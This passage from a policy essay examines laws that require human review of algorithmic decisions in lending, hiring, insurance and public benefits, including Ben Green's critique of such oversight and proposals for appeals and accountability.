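Colorado's rules have been less stable. In 2024 it passed the first broad American state law on AI in important decisions such as lending and hiring. The law covered AI that was a "substantial factor" in a decision, even if a person signed off on the decision, and let people appeal against an unfavourable result, with human review where technically feasible. The legislature postponed the law to 30 June 2026, then appears to have replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower act due to apply from 1 January 2027. The new act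 apparently keeps human review, but only as far as is commercially reasonable. If so, a company that makes many small decisions could argue that reviewing them costs too much.

Several states go further for medical care and require a clinician to make certain decisions. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a licensed physician or other qualified health professional to deny, delay or change care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. The clinician must consider the patient's history and circumstances. Texas bars companies that review treatment requests from using an automated system to make such a refusal, even in part. In Arizona, a medical director must review each denial individually and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

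These laws divide authority by outcome. An insurer's software can generally approve an operation by itself but can't refuse one, so clinicians need to decide only the cases the software would refuse. This makes sense if a wrong refusal does much more harm than a wrong approval. It also gives insurers a reason to automate approvals, which would benefit patients but could raise premiums.

A clinician's signature doesn't guarantee that she has considered the case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna disputed the account, but denials made this way would satisfy a rule that only requires a clinician's signature. The duties to consider individual circumstances are better, provided that regulators check how long the reviews take.

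### Green's objection

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), argues that most rules of this kind wrongly assume that people can spot and correct an algorithm's errors. Green examined 41 policies from around the world. Some prohibit solely automated decisions, some stress that officials may depart from the algorithm, and others demand that human involvement be meaningful. All of them make this assumption, but Green concludes from the experimental evidence that people mostly can't spot and correct the errors, even with training or an explanation of the output.

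If Green is right, the rules may be harmful as well as useless. A government can answer criticism of a flawed algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final word. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score from a secret commercial algorithm when sentencing, partly because they were free to disregard it. The official may also take the blame for the algorithm's failures, as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

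The evidence from bail courts and coding agents mostly supports Green's first claim, but the claim is too general. The car-parts buyers improved on their software for new products, and people were better than the AI at identifying birds and better still with its help. A more accurate claim would be that a legislature can't assume oversight works for a given task, because this depends on what the overseer knows and how often the algorithm is wrong.

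This weaker claim is enough to support most of Green's proposal to replace human oversight with institutional oversight. Under this proposal, an agency that wants to use an algorithm must first justify using one at all and show evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public must then be able to review this justification, and a democratic body must approve it before the agency can go ahead.

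For a benefits office, the first stage might mean giving 20 caseworkers 100 old cases each, with ten known errors among the algorithm's recommendations. If the caseworkers on average correct only one of the ten errors and wrongly change three correct recommendations, the office can't present them as a safeguard. It would have to improve the algorithm, change the caseworkers' job or give up the plan. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 clearly requires such a test.

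The AI Act contains a weak version of the first stage. Public bodies and some private firms, including lenders that score customers, must assess the effects of many high-risk systems on people's rights before using them, and must describe their arrangements for human oversight. They don't have to show that the arrangements work, and no elected body has to approve them.

Green's proposal also has drawbacks. Public approval would be slow, and the agency might have to seek it again whenever the algorithm changed substantially. Officials also make many errors without algorithms, so delay can keep a bad system in place longer. The proposal is meant for governments. A private firm has no electorate to consult, though it could still run the test on its own staff.

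### What a person is for

The best replies to Green don't depend on people being good at catching errors in a stream of cases. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles for a person, one of which is correcting errors. Others include giving reasons for a decision, answering for it, and taking over when the system fails. The paper recommends that lawmakers decide which role they want a person to fill before requiring one, since each role calls for different skills and working conditions.

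One such role is to hear people who contest a decision. Kaminski and Urban argue for a right to contest AI decisions in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021). A person who hears appeals has two advantages over one who checks every case. She sees far fewer cases, and the applicant can give her information that the algorithm didn't have.

Suppose an agency's software refuses 10,000 applications, 400 of them wrongly. If 30 per cent of the wrongly refused applicants appeal, and 3 per cent of the correctly refused applicants do, the agency gets 408 appeals. Reviewing them at 20 minutes each takes 136 hours. If the reviewer corrects 80 per cent of the wrong refusals she sees, she corrects 96. If she instead spent those 136 hours reviewing all 10,000 refusals, she would have 49 seconds per case and would have to spot 24 per cent of the errors to correct as many. She would probably also reverse some correct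 refusals.

But the appeals leave 304 wrong refusals in place, most of them because the applicant never appealed. People who are ill, busy or unsure of the language are probably less likely to appeal, so the remaining errors may fall mostly on those least able to cope with them. The agency could invite appeals more actively, or check a random sample of uncontested refusals. The right to human intervention in Article 22 has the same weakness, because it helps only those who use it.

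Accountability is a second reason to involve a person, but it doesn't justify a reviewer for every case. Someone who has lost a benefit needs an official who can explain the decision and a body that must pay if it was unlawful. The tribunal in the Air Canada case held the company liable for its chatbot's answer, whether or not an employee had approved it. A law meant to make somebody answerable for an algorithm should name a person who can change or suspend it, since a reviewer without that power can't fix its faults.

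The third reply is that a review before adoption, such as Green proposes, can test only for failures that somebody has thought of. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve more missiles and because ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as launches.

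One famous success is weak evidence of how often people notice such errors, and at Wimbledon nobody noticed for three points that the line-calling system was off. But unlike many reviewers, Petrov understood the system well enough to doubt it, had a second source of information, and wasn't approving hundreds of harmless alarms a day. Green's two stages could also be used to check for these conditions, by asking an agency to show that someone can recognise a failure and has practised stopping the system.
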